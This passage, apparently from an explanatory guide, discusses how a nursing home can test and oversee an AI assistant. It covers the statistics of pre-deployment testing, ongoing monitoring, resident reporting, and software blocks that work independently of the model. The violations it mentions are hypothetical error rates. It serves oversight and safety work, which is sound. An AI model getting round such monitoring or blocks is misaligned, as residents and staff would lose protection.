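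The nursing home can test its assistant before using it, but a clean result doesn't rule out violations. If the assistant breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, the chance that 300 random test conversations contain no violation is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 clean tests make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but the rate could still be close to 1%. With 80 residents who each have ten conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean eight violations a day. The home therefore has to keep checking after the assistant is in use, and residents need an easy way to report messages that shouldn't have been sent.

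The home can enforce some rules without depending on the model's training. The supplier can block messages to relatives with ordinary software that refuses any address outside the staff list. That software can't stop complaints about Anna from reaching her, because the model first has to recognise that "she scrubs too hard" is about Anna.
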